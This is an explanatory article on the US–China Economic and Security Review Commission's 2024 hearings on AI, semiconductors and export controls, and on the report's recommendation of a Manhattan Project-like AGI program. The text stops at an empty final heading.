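# The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 technology hearings and its call for an AGI program

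## What the Commission is and how it worked in 2024

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission is an advisory body of the US Congress. Its twelve members examine how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security, and they send Congress a report with recommendations every year. In 2024 they held six public hearings. Two of these, on 1 February and 23 May, covered artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technology, semiconductors and the rules on selling technology to China. The first recommendation in that year's report, published on 19 November, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program, a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence.

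Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no single agreed meaning. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* uses the term for systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would outperform the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition is much more demanding than the first. A system could match a competent person at everything and still be worse at chemistry than the best living chemist, and many people in the field would already call such a system AGI.

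### Origin and mandate

Congress created the Commission on 30 October 2000, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001. Earlier that month, President Clinton had signed the law allowing permanent normal trade relations with China, which meant ordinary tariffs without a yearly review. The Commission's task was to monitor the security implications of that trade. According to its *Charter*, which reprints the statute, it took over staff, materials and leased offices from the Trade Deficit Review Commission. The new Commission was first called the Security Review Commission, and Congress added "Economic and" in 2003.

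The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three of the Commission's twelve members, according to its *About Us* page. In the Senate, the president pro tempore formally appoints members on the leaders' recommendation. Each party's leaders fill six seats whichever party controls Congress, so neither side can outvote the other when every seat is full. Terms run for about two years, end on 31 December and are renewable. The statute requires appointees to have expertise in national security and US–China relations. The members elect their own chair and vice chair, and all votes count equally.

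The Commission can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and seek information from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and other agencies. It can recommend action to Congress or the president but cannot make policy, and its statute does not require either of them to act or reply. *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, a trade-law firm's commentary on the 2024 report, describes the Commission as generally hardline on China and observes that its recommendations often lead to no action.

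Some of the Commission's recommendations are followed by government action. At the 23 May hearing, Commissioner Michael Wessel pointed out that in 2021 the Commission had recommended screening American investment in China, and that the Biden administration was now building such a system. This does not prove that the recommendation caused the policy, since others were asking for the same thing. But it illustrates how a body like the Commission has influence. It can put a proposal on record early, and someone with the authority to act may later adopt it.

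### The policy setting in early 2024

The commissioners began their 2024 work about fourteen months after OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. ChatGPT's success made most members of Congress feel they had to have a view on AI, which had previously been a subject for specialists.

By then, the US government had already started to restrict what China could buy. Export controls forbid selling listed goods, software and know-how abroad, or require a license to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of the controls relevant here. In October 2022, BIS put new controls on sales to China of the most advanced computing chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The aim was to limit China's access to compute, the processing power in chips and data centers that developers need to train and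 run AI models. The government focused on chips largely because they are easier to control than ideas or published research. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, after chip designers began offering Chinese customers products that fell just below the original limits.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. A listing restricts sales to a named buyer, whereas the October rules restrict sales of a kind of product to a whole country. A listed buyer therefore has an incentive to set up a new company under another name.

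In August 2023 President Biden also ordered the Treasury Department to draft rules that would ban some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to report others. Policy was still unsettled when the Commission met in May 2024, which left it plenty of room to give advice. The Treasury rules were unfinished, and Commissioner Leland Miller said in opening the *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024) that policymakers still lacked consensus on the scope, coverage and enforcement of both the chip controls and the investment framework.

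### One yearly cycle

Congress requires each report to discuss eleven areas, which range from weapons proliferation and energy to currency policy and the safety of imported food. The commissioners decide what hearings to hold within those areas. The list, which Congress last rewrote in December 2014, does not mention AI by name. AI falls under broader areas: the transfer of advanced technology to China, the adequacy of US export control law, and the modernization of China's armed forces (the People's Liberation Army).

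Two commissioners lead each hearing, and they can be from opposite parties. The 13 June hearing, for example, was co-chaired by Cliff Sims, an appointee of the Republican Speaker, and Carte Goodwin, an appointee of the Senate's Democratic leader. The table lists the six hearings of 2024 with the report chapters on the same subjects.

| Date | Subject | Co-chairs | Witnesses | Chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
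| 1 February | Current and emerging technologies | Helberg, Wessel | 9 | 3 |
| 1 March | Safety and supply of Chinese consumer products | Cleveland, Glas | 10 | 4 |
| 21 March | China's ability to keep US forces out of a regional conflict | Price, Schriver | 12 | 8 |
| 19 April | China and the Middle East | Friedberg, Stivers | 9 | 5 |
| 23 May | Trade, investment and technology strategy | Miller, Wessel | 11 | 6 |
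| 13 June | Stockpiling and mobilization for conflict | Sims, Goodwin | 8 | 7 |

The Commission gives a total of 59 witnesses. The figure of twelve for 21 March comes from subtracting the number of names in the other five transcripts from that total. The page for the Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) shows that each hearing has a matching chapter. The other four chapters are two reviews of the year and one each on Taiwan and Hong Kong.

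The Commission starts preparing for a hearing some weeks ahead. Its *Notice of Open Public Hearing* (2024) for 1 February appeared in the government's official gazette on 17 January, announcing the co-chairs and subjects and inviting any interested party to file a written statement. The Commission also sends witnesses questions in advance. Harris published the eight questions that a lawyer testifying on 1 March had to answer in *The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. In *China's Military Objectives and Operational Experience in the Middle East*, Rumley (2024) answered one that directly asked what Congress should do. Witnesses are therefore a direct source of recommendations, and one way to start tracing a recommendation is to look for a witness who proposed it.

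Each witness submits a written statement, which the Commission puts on its website, and then has seven minutes to speak before the commissioners ask questions. Most of the evidence is in the written statements. In the Commission's *Hearing on Current and Emerging Technologies* (2024), the first witness, the trade lawyer Nazak Nikakhtar, has a three-page spoken statement and a 46-page written one. Commissioners can also send questions after the hearing, and the Commission prints the answers as "questions for the record". Three witnesses from the 1 February hearing answered such questions. Christoph Hebeisen, a security researcher at the company Lookout who had not appeared on any of the panels, contributed a statement for the record.

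The hearings are only the public part of the evidence. In their letter sending the report to Congress, chairman Robin Cleveland and vice chair Reva Price wrote that the Commission had also received briefings, some of them classified, from executive agencies, the intelligence community, foreign officials and outside experts. Members traveled to Taiwan and Japan and visited three US military commands. The letter's examples of briefing topics include Europe's views on China, Taiwan's priorities under its new president and China's overhead surveillance, but not AI. The list is not complete. The Commission includes what it learns in these briefings in the public report or, where necessary, in a classified annex. A recommendation with no source in the hearings may therefore still rest on evidence the Commission received privately.

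A professional staff of about twenty researches and drafts the text. In 2024 the analysts worked in two teams, one for economics and trade and the other for security and foreign affairs. Their writing can draw quite directly on testimony. The Mitchell Institute reported in *Mitchell Fellow Michael Dahm's Testimony Informs U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) that the chapter on Chinese military capabilities cited its researcher's March testimony extensively. The commissioners then have to agree on the result. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), Cleveland thanked the staff for their patience with the commissioners as they worked toward a bipartisan consensus, which suggests that reaching it took some effort.

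The 2024 report was current to 11 October, more than eight months after the February hearing and about three and a half weeks before the presidential election. All twelve commissioners voted to approve it. In a further vote, they chose ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important for Congress. The AGI program is the first of these ten key recommendations.

In their letter, Cleveland and Price reported a unanimous vote of twelve for the document as a whole, but gave no tally for any single recommendation. A commissioner could have supported the package while caring little for some of its parts. The choice of the ten recommendations is better evidence of what the group considered urgent, although Cleveland and Price did not explain whether the ten are ranked.

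### Who sat on the Commission

The opening page of the printed transcript of the 1 February hearing lists seven commissioners: Cleveland, then acting chairman, Price, Aaron Friedberg, Kimberly Glas, Jacob Helberg, Randall Schriver and Wessel. Seven is the smallest possible majority of the twelve-member Commission. The other five commissioners who approved the report in the fall joined after that hearing, two of them as returning members.

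Three of the appointments came within days. Speaker Mike Johnson appointed Sims, a former deputy director of national intelligence under President Trump, on 5 February, as Axios reported in *Cliff Sims, Trumpworld China hawk, named to U.S.-China commission* (2024). Johnson also chose Miller, who runs a firm that collects data on the Chinese economy. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed Jonathan Stivers in a letter also dated 5 February, *Communication from the Democratic Leader* (2024). Stivers had been a commissioner in 2017 and 2018 and, more recently, Democratic staff director of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. All three names appear in the transcript of the Commission's 1 March *Hearing on Consumer Products from China* (2024), by which time Cleveland was full chairman.

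The Commission still had ten members at its *Hearing on China and the Middle East* (2024) on 19 April. By 23 May, Goodwin and Michael Kuiken, both appointees of the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had joined, bringing the total to twelve. The Commission's *Former Commission Members* page lists Goodwin in every report cycle from 2012 to 2023, so his absence in the spring was a gap between terms. Wessel welcomed Kuiken as a new member at the May hearing.

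Kuiken also brought recent experience of AI policy. The Commission's biography of him (2024), posted on 10 May, describes nearly 23 years working in the Senate. It also describes a leading part in passing the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking, and a key role in the Senate's AI Insight Forums, where senators met outside experts. The Commission's *Commission Members* page lists him as vice chair and Schriver as chair for the 2026 cycle. Miller, Price and Stivers also remain from the 2024 group.

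Five of the twelve votes for the report thus came from people who were not listed as commissioners when the Commission took its main testimony on AI. They had the transcript, and even the latest arrivals had more than four months to read it before the text was final, so the timing doesn't prove that they voted carelessly. But they had no chance to question the February witnesses as commissioners, and Goodwin and Kuiken had no such chance at any hearing before May.

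## The February 2024 hearing on current and emerging technologies

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission began its 2024 hearings on 1 February with three panels of three witnesses each. The first panel covered Chinese information technology in American networks, the second military uses of AI and quantum technology, and the third commercial AI, biotechnology and batteries. Eight of the nine witnesses had never testified to the Commission before, although two of them, Jacob Stokes and Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, had once worked on its staff. In their opening statements, included in the Commission's transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the two co-chairs gave quite different accounts of the problem.

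### The co-chairs

Jacob Helberg argued that technology determines how rich and strong a country is. He said that Nigeria has more than 21 times Israel's population and 37 billion barrels of oil reserves, yet Israel has the larger economy and the stronger military, and "the reason is technology". China has about four times as many people as the United States. If it matched American technology and productivity, he argued, it could have four times America's gross domestic product (GDP) and "maybe four times our military". Helberg concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that American policy should aim for dominance.

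The arithmetic in this argument is right. GDP is population times output per person, so if output per person is equal, a country with four times the people has four times the GDP. But the same arithmetic weakens the conclusion. If Americans produced 20 percent more per person than the Chinese, China's economy would still be about 3.3 times as large. To keep the larger economy, the United States would have to stay more than four times as productive per person, which is much more than an ordinary technological lead. In early 2024, US output per person was about six times China's at market exchange rates. After adjusting for lower prices in China, it was closer to three times, and on that measure China's economy was already larger.

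Helberg's other premises are weaker. Israel and Nigeria differ in schooling, institutions, history and much else, so comparing them can't show that technology is the cause. Two countries with the same technology aren't necessarily equally productive, because firms have to put it to use. Ngor Luong, who testified that afternoon, quoted President Xi Jinping's 2021 complaint that China was weak at turning research into practical applications. A country's military strength depends on the share of GDP it spends on defense, how well it spends the money, and who its allies are. Helberg gave a good reason to worry about China catching up across its whole economy, but much less reason to think that reaching any single technology first would decide the competition between the two countries.

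Michael Wessel was more worried about dependence. He pointed to Chinese drug makers' role in supplying lifesaving medicines, to the amino acids and vitamins in animal feed, and to batteries, where China already dominated important parts of the supply chain. A country that leads in technology can still be vulnerable if it can't quickly replace something a rival makes. Wessel also thought the West had advanced the Chinese Communist Party's goals with its money and know-how, often unwittingly. He wanted the response to leave room for technology to meet human needs in medicine, agriculture and education.

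The first panel was mostly about dependence of this kind. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior Commerce Department official, counted more than 700 items essential to American national security, most of them with supply chains wholly or largely in China. She argued that the government had the legal power to keep risky Chinese hardware out but that "the will does not exist". The drone maker DJI, for example, was on the Entity List but still accounted for well over 70 percent of commercial drone use in the United States. Ivan Tsarynny, chief executive of the data-protection company Feroot Security, drew on his childhood in the Soviet Union and speculated that the head of TikTok or its Chinese parent, ByteDance, could not refuse a demand from party officials. Jack Corrigan, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supported bans on buying risky equipment but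 wanted the government to aim them at high-risk sectors and help pay for them. Congress had provided $1.9 billion to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in commercial networks, but the approved applications came to about $5 billion. Corrigan estimated that subsidizing wider bans would cost at least tens of billions.

### AI in the Chinese military

Stokes, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wanted from AI. Chinese planners describe three stages of modernization. Mechanization means fielding modern equipment, informatization means linking that equipment to networks, and "intelligentization" means adding AI and other emerging technologies. In 2020 they set a goal of speeding up all three together by 2027. In a fight with American forces, the PLA would try to cut the communications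 and supply links that hold them together, so that it might not have to destroy them ship by ship. It would need AI to find the weak links during a battle, because that requires processing information faster than people can.

Stokes relied on a 2021 CSET study of 343 equipment contracts for evidence of what the PLA was buying. Its researchers found seven areas of AI investment, including autonomous vehicles, surveillance, predictive maintenance, electronic warfare and automated target recognition. Contracts show what an army wants, but Stokes said there was little public information about the AI systems the PLA had fielded. China was the world's largest exporter of military drones, but a drone can still have a human pilot on the ground. As far as Stokes could tell, none of the PLA's lethal weapons had meaningful autonomy from AI. He thought the PLA probably already used AI for some cyber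 operations and simple surveillance. He expected logistics, maintenance and training to come next because commercial systems already did similar jobs.

Stokes gave several reasons why China might fall short: immature technology, too few trained people, corruption, rivalry between parts of the military, and the cost of maintaining the ships and aircraft it had recently built. The party's insistence on control could either discourage or encourage the use of AI. When Cleveland asked whether AI would move decisions away from Beijing, Stokes replied that mid-level officers might avoid systems that fail in unexpected ways, because they would be held responsible for the political as well as the military results. But leaders who distrust their officers might like a machine that carries their orders down through the ranks. He thought it was too early to know which would happen.

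Stokes thought the most likely risk was that better maintenance, logistics and training could each add a little to Chinese military power until the balance had shifted. He also described more dramatic possibilities. For example, AI might help a country track mobile missiles or even submarines, which would make a rival doubt that its own nuclear forces could survive a first strike. These uses were still theoretical. He wrote that any military revolution from AI was in its infancy, "if it happens at all".

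He made five recommendations:

- constrain China's progress in AI for military and repressive purposes, but narrowly
- build American military AI, with thorough testing and a faster purchasing system
- shape international rules on military AI
- talk with China about the risks, with modest expectations
- put more intelligence resources into tracking what the PLA can actually do

Aaron Friedberg questioned the first of these, asking how anyone could aim controls at military uses of a technology as general as electricity. Stokes agreed that this was very hard, if not impossible, especially in China, where the military can draw on commercial technology. He said he meant that the United States should control what it could without damaging the companies behind its own progress. That is a sensible policy, but it is narrow because it avoids harming American firms, and it would restrict civilian AI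 in China too. Stokes suggested that talks with China start with how each side tests its systems and with keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions. He said an arms control agreement with verification was "miles, perhaps even decades away".

Price asked what Congress could do about the intelligence gap. Stokes suggested requiring a new section on military AI in the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, along with briefings for the relevant committees. This was one of the day's most practical ideas, since it would be cheap and the witnesses repeatedly said how little they knew.

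Helberg's questions show how a hearing can make weak evidence look stronger. He asked whether ByteDance might be using TikTok data to train a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Beauchamp-Mustafaga said he had no specific information. Stokes said it stood to reason that ByteDance probably was, if it could get the data. Helberg then asked Stokes to confirm "for the record" that there was a risk, and he said yes. That answer is reasonable, because there can be a risk without proof that ByteDance had used the data this way, but it isn't evidence of what ByteDance was doing.

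### Generative AI and influence operations

Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had read Chinese military writings on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). He warned that the technology could make influence operations on social media cheaper, larger and harder to detect, mostly because fake personas would be more believable. PLA authors discussed three main uses: running large networks of automated accounts, offering the public AI models with a built-in bias, and undermining support for an opponent's leaders. He found no PLA text that called for China to build biased models itself. Much of the discussion of biased models concerned the fear that Western models would spread Western values in China.

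He also found no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations. He argued that it could, based partly on the work of Li Bicheng, a researcher with long ties to the PLA. Li had been designing systems for "online public opinion struggle" since at least 2016. By 2019 he was imagining one that would write and distribute posts automatically, and by 2024 the technology to build it existed. Other evidence concerned different Chinese actors. Microsoft reported in September 2023 that suspected Chinese accounts had begun using AI-made images, which drew more engagement from real users than their earlier material. Taiwanese officials accused China's Ministry of State Security of making videos with AI voices and fake hosts before the January 2024 election, though the videos reportedly gained little attention.

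Beauchamp-Mustafaga also argued that the PLA did not need the best models for influence operations. He judged that even the original ChatGPT would be "more than adequate". In April 2023, researchers at a Chinese military supplier had reported that domestic experts put China two to three years behind ChatGPT. China had about 130 large language models in development by September, but American models still led at the end of the year. If Beauchamp-Mustafaga was right, a bigger American lead in the most advanced models would do little to reduce the threat from influence operations.

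His most striking evidence was a 2021 paper by PLA researchers, who trained models on the Twitter posts of 21 prominent American politicians, used them to predict how 20 senators and governors viewed China, and had intelligence analysts check the results. Beauchamp-Mustafaga concluded that the work seemed designed to identify politicians for China to support or oppose. This is plausible, especially since American intelligence had found that China tacitly approved efforts to influence a handful of races in 2022. But the researchers said their purpose was to help analysts assess American politics, and a government might want to know what foreign politicians think without planning to interfere in their elections.

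Beauchamp-Mustafaga's many proposals to Congress included labels for AI-generated content on social media, investment in detection, media literacy training, and a declassified assessment of foreign interference after the 2024 election. Randall Schriver asked whether labeling was technically simple. Beauchamp-Mustafaga said that making such content was much easier than identifying it, especially at scale. This is a serious problem for mandatory labels, since covert operators will not label their own posts. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no figure when Price asked how much money detection would need.

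Beauchamp-Mustafaga was unusual in also asking Congress to examine American conduct. PLA authors believed that the United States was already using such methods against China, and some cited this as a reason to respond in kind. He therefore proposed an independent review of whether American information operations did more good than harm. He also wanted to explore an agreement with China against AI-driven manipulation. He thought China might well break it, but that Washington could then at least publicly hold Beijing to its promise.

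### Chinese investment and AI rules

Luong, a CSET analyst, described how the Chinese state pays for AI. In her written statement, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024), she reported that China's total research and development spending, across all fields and not only AI, exceeded $421 billion in 2022. In 2018, the government also launched a national AI "megaproject" to speed up work in universities, companies and laboratories. This was the closest thing in her testimony to a Chinese national AI program, but she did not describe it as an effort to build AGI.

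Luong gave most attention to government guidance funds, which are meant to draw private money into industries the state prioritizes. An agency sets a target for the fund and puts in the first 20 to 30 percent, so that investors who would otherwise find AI too risky will supply the rest. Luong found that those investors are often state-owned companies and state-run banks, so part of the money they add is also the state's. Many funds raise less than they planned, and much of what they raise never reaches productive projects. Some regions set up AI funds despite having few AI companies. Fundraising in 2022 was 35 percent lower than the year before.

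These funds can still matter because they can give the state a stake in private companies. Civilian AI is also hard to separate from military AI. In 2020, for example, the PLA gave 4Paradigm, a commercial AI company, a contract for decision-making software. Luong thought China had become a leader in AI research by measures such as publications and citations, but found it hard to say how innovative its companies were compared with American ones.

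China had also moved quickly to regulate AI. Its main rules covered recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. A draft standard would treat a source of training data as unsafe if more than 5 percent of it was "illegal and unhealthy information". Luong expected this limit to push companies toward state-approved material. Clear rules can help companies know what they may sell, but firms were already worried about the cost of compliance. Luong thought it was too early to know how the rules would affect innovation.

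Luong asked Congress for better evidence on Chinese technology, perhaps from a new center for open-source intelligence. She also wanted carefully drawn limits on American investment in Chinese military AI, covering both named companies and particular uses, and more information shared with allies about worrying investments. She found that China's heavy state spending had been wasteful and had produced uneven results, which weakens the case for copying its methods.

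### Quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries

Edward Parker, a physicist at RAND, judged the United States ahead in quantum sensing and quantum computing, though China was close behind in one leading approach to computing. He judged China ahead in quantum communications. Chinese scientists had built a 2,000-kilometer network between Beijing and Shanghai that uses quantum effects to protect messages, and had launched the only two satellites known to do the same from space. But the US National Security Agency considered the method unsuitable for its most sensitive systems, so China led in a technology that the United States had largely chosen not to pursue.

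Atomic clocks were the only quantum technology that any military was publicly known to have deployed, and Parker said one could argue that all countries were still "tied at zero". Citing a 2019 report by the US National Academies, he wrote that quantum computers were unlikely to be able to break codes before 2030, but he did not predict that they would do so soon afterward.

Parker recommended funding basic research and training more skilled workers, including people from abroad. He thought export controls on particular Chinese organizations carried little risk, but that broad controls could slow science and hurt an American industry that had no significant revenue yet. He also wanted the government to monitor the finances of small companies, the movement of talent, and the supply chain, where a single Finnish company made most of the extremely cold refrigerators that some quantum computers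 need. He thought none of these called for immediate action.

The other two witnesses on the third panel addressed Wessel's examples of dependence. Michelle Rozo, vice chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, covered Chinese biotechnology, including agriculture and drugs. Jeffrey Nadaner, a former Pentagon official then at the data company Govini, covered batteries, including the risks of using Chinese ones in military systems and critical infrastructure. That morning, Nikakhtar had cited Nadaner's research estimating that about 41 percent of the supply chains for Pentagon weapons and infrastructure relied on Chinese semiconductors.

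### What reached Chapter 3

Chapter 3 of the commission's November report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, draws on the February hearing, consultations with experts and open-source research. Several of its findings resemble the testimony. The commissioners found that the United States led in AI models, that China was developing AI for unmanned systems, decision-making and "cognitive warfare", and that state support for Chinese technology had produced mixed results. Like Parker, they found China ahead in quantum communications and apparently behind in other quantum technologies.

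The recommendations follow the witnesses less closely. Parker's influence is clearest in the proposals to fund quantum research and draw up a "roadmap" of the quantum supply chain. But the commissioners also wanted the government to "vertically integrate" in quantum technology, linking the stages from research to finished products, alone or with partners. That is a much more active policy than the monitoring Parker suggested. In line with the concerns of Wessel and Nikakhtar, the commissioners proposed restricting Chinese batteries in the power grid and extending planned rules on connected vehicles to other connected devices. On biotechnology, Rozo's subject, they recommended tighter oversight of Chinese involvement and more federal investment.

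The chapter's recommendations omit most of the AI witnesses' specific requests, including labels for AI-generated content, a report on election interference, a new section in the Pentagon's China report and an open-source intelligence center. They also omit Luong's advice on American investment in China, although investment policy had its own chapter.

The chapter's first recommendation is the program to acquire AGI. Stokes, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Luong did not recommend such a program. "AGI", "general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "Manhattan" do not appear in either co-chair's opening statement, the second panel's written statements, or the commissioners' questions to that panel. Stokes came closest when he urged the United States to stay at the cutting edge of military AI, but he meant testing, buying and deploying existing kinds of system. The recommendation is closer to Helberg's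 opening statement, which called AI "a factory for intelligence" and said that technology dominance "should be our north star".

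## The May 2024 hearing and the evidence on semiconductors

On 23 May 2024 the Commission held a hearing on the tools the United States was using to hold back Chinese technology. The second of four panels covered export controls, mostly on chips, and the third covered American investment in China. The witnesses included Kevin Wolf, a partner at the law firm Akin who had run export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama; Giovanna Cinelli, of George Mason University's National Security Institute, who had practiced national security law for 37 years; and Peter Harrell, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former White House official. None of the three opposed controls on advanced chips, but they disagreed about how to run the controls and how far to extend them.

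### How a chip control works

An exporter starts by classifying the product. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, each with a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main test for a chip is its score, which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A score of 4,800 or more puts the chip in the most tightly controlled group.

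Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running AI models, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its score is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. To sell H200s to a Chinese company in early 2026, a seller had to apply to BIS for a license, and BIS would consult the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Until that January, officials applied a presumption of denial, which meant the seller had to persuade them to make an exception. A rule effective 15 January replaced this with case-by-case review for some chips, including the H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. One condition in the Federal Register is that shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of shipments to customers for use in the United States.

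If the company ordered through a subsidiary in Malaysia, the seller would still need a license. Since November 2023, this requirement has depended on where the buyer has its headquarters as well as where the chips are going. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce a broader rule from the last days of the Biden administration, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes uncertainty over whether the older requirement still applied. About a year later, BIS issued guidance confirming that it did, as Quartz (2026) reported.

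Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. For example, a Chinese company on the Entity List might design its own chip and have a factory in Taiwan make it. If BIS has marked the company as subject to the rule, the factory needs an American license before it can deliver the chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. The rule reaches very far because, as Wolf told the Commission, every semiconductor in the world is made partly with equipment that depends on American technology. He also warned that foreign manufacturers could eventually design out the American content.

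### What controls should aim at

Wolf told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that American policy had been fairly coherent since the fall of 2022. It aimed to stop or delay Chinese production of advanced chips, the equipment for making them, the computing chips used for AI, and supercomputers. Older controls mostly covered goods with a direct link to a weapon. The newer ones covered goods several steps removed, such as the machines that make chips for the computers that help design a missile. For emerging technologies, Wolf would start with a weapon or intelligence system and work backward to the commercial goods it needed.

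Harrell wanted to go further. In his written statement, *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell* (2024), he looked for chokepoints, products that China needs and cannot readily get at home. He thought the chip controls targeted such products, and he proposed a similar search across the 18 technologies on a White House list and in older industries that support China's military, such as aerospace. He argued that the threat of sanctions had not stopped Russia from invading Ukraine and might not stop China from attacking Taiwan, so it would be better to weaken China's military beforehand. He conceded that unilateral US controls on aerospace would often hurt American companies without slowing China much, but he hoped that European anger over China's support for Russia's arms industry would make joint action possible.

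Cinelli was more concerned with whether companies could follow the rules. She counted at least 15 official definitions of AI. In April 2024, BIS had issued a third chip rule to correct those of 2022 and 2023, in some cases restoring restrictions it had dropped. Cinelli thought a purely reactive system would always be behind. Harrell saw the revisions as a strength, because officials could start with narrow rules and expand them as they found gaps.

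Harrell is probably right that nobody could have written the rules correctly the first time, since companies and smugglers adapt. But the later confusion over Chinese subsidiaries supports Cinelli, because frequent changes can create new gaps if honest exporters no longer know which rules apply.

### How far allies have to join

Wolf mainly argued that controls last only if the other countries that make a technology adopt them too. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some equipment for making advanced chips, and he expected these shared controls to be quite effective. But neither country stopped its citizens from servicing equipment already in China, and no other country had an equivalent of the Entity List, so foreign companies could do work that American law barred their American competitors from doing. Wolf said that controls sometimes took 20 years to become ineffective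 and sometimes two days.

Wolf also reported that most people he met at conferences in allied countries did not believe the controls were about security. He described one attitude as "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." He wanted the government to win allies over with evidence, and he listed 16 possible rewards for joining, from easier visas to G7 membership. He admitted that most of them were probably bad ideas.

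Harrell agreed that joint controls were better, but argued that allies often won't move until the United States has acted. He also suggested sanctions on companies in countries outside the American-led controls if they sold advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, which was much more coercive than anything Wolf proposed. The chip controls partly support Harrell's argument, since Japan and the Netherlands followed within about a year. But Harrell himself cited trade data suggesting that Chinese chipmakers had used the delay to speed up their purchases before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect.

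The hearing produced little hard evidence that the chip controls were working. Wolf called his own assessment "anecdotes and impressions" and said that BIS could not properly evaluate most of its controls. The best figures were about Russia. Harrell cited a Kyiv School of Economics study that found Russian imports of critical components in late 2023 were about 29 percent below their prewar level, while imports of goods used on the battlefield were down by only about 10 percent. Of roughly 2,800 foreign components that experts recovered from Russian weapons, 95 percent came from Western companies. Even broad controls, then, seem to reduce supply without cutting it off.

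### What Congress should change

Wolf wanted a new international body for export controls because Russia could block decisions in the main existing ones. He also asked for a special envoy to persuade allies full time and a Commerce Department office to assess whether controls worked. Harrell supported the envoy and proposed an economics unit at BIS.

Cinelli asked for one list of controlled items, one list of restricted parties, and more information from the government about suspect companies and the reasons for license decisions. She had compared 19 lists and often found the same company on ten or eleven of them. Harrell replied that the lists carried different penalties for a reason, and that putting Huawei on the harshest one, for example, could disrupt European phone networks that still used its equipment. When Commissioner Schriver asked about creating a single export control agency,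 Wolf, who had spent seven years trying to do so, supported the idea, but Cinelli opposed it because she feared groupthink.

Commissioner Miller asked why license decisions were not public. Wolf thought the standards should be public, but that details of individual applications should stay with the agencies and congressional committees so that companies would be candid. Cinelli wanted more openness and noted that the Treasury had released hundreds of pages of sanctions licenses after a request from the *New York Times*. Wolf also warned against judging BIS by its high approval rate, since companies rarely apply for licenses they expect it to refuse.

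Commissioner Kuiken asked Harrell about another law like the CHIPS and Science Act, perhaps covering AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. Harrell estimated that private companies and investors were already putting $100 billion to $300 billion a year into AI. If the government found another $5 billion or $10 billion, he said, he would spend it on basic research, because applied development already had plenty of money. This exchange was the closest the panel came to the question behind the AGI proposal, and Harrell's answer is a reason to doubt the proposal.

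### American investment in Chinese technology

The third panel discussed an inconsistency in US rules, which let American investors fund a Chinese company's work on a technology that American exporters could not sell to that company. Derek Scissors, of the American Enterprise Institute, thought the debate paid too little attention to stocks and bonds. American holdings of Chinese securities had grown by about $860 billion from 2017 to 2020, while direct investment in mainland China totaled $126 billion at the end of 2022. He wanted Congress to choose three to six critical sectors and ban all American investment that might help China in them.

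Emily Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security, was more worried about the business expertise that comes with an investment. She proposed banning investment in military technology, advanced chips and the most powerful AI systems, and requiring notice to the government of other risky deals. She also wanted to ban investment in named companies, but Scissors objected that China could easily move assets from one company to another. Both wanted a law because a later president can revoke an executive order. Congress wrote investment restrictions into law in December 2025, as part of the annual defense act.

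### Chips and cloud computing in the November report

In Chapter 3 of its report, the Commission estimated that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in making leading-edge logic chips, or processors, in high volume. The Chinese state had invested more than $150 billion in semiconductors since 2014, and China imported $42.5 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2023. Those imports show how much China still depended on foreign suppliers. Some of the equipment may also have been stockpiled before new controls, in which case it would help Chinese factories for years.

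The chapter also mentions Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip that is a domestic alternative to Nvidia's products. It shows that a Chinese company could design a serious AI chip, but China could still be five years behind in manufacturing, because making some good chips is much easier than making millions of them cheaply with few defects. A five-year gap in chipmaking also does not mean a five-year gap in AI, because developers can use imported chips, link together more of the weaker ones, or rent computing power.

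The commissioners found that the United States led in total computing power and cloud services, but that cloud computing increased the risk of "leakage" to China. For example, a data center in Malaysia could lawfully buy advanced chips and rent them over the internet to a company in Beijing, which could train a model on them without the chips ever entering China. Renting leaves the United States with more leverage than smuggling does, since the data center can cut a customer off.

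### The fourth recommendation and what followed

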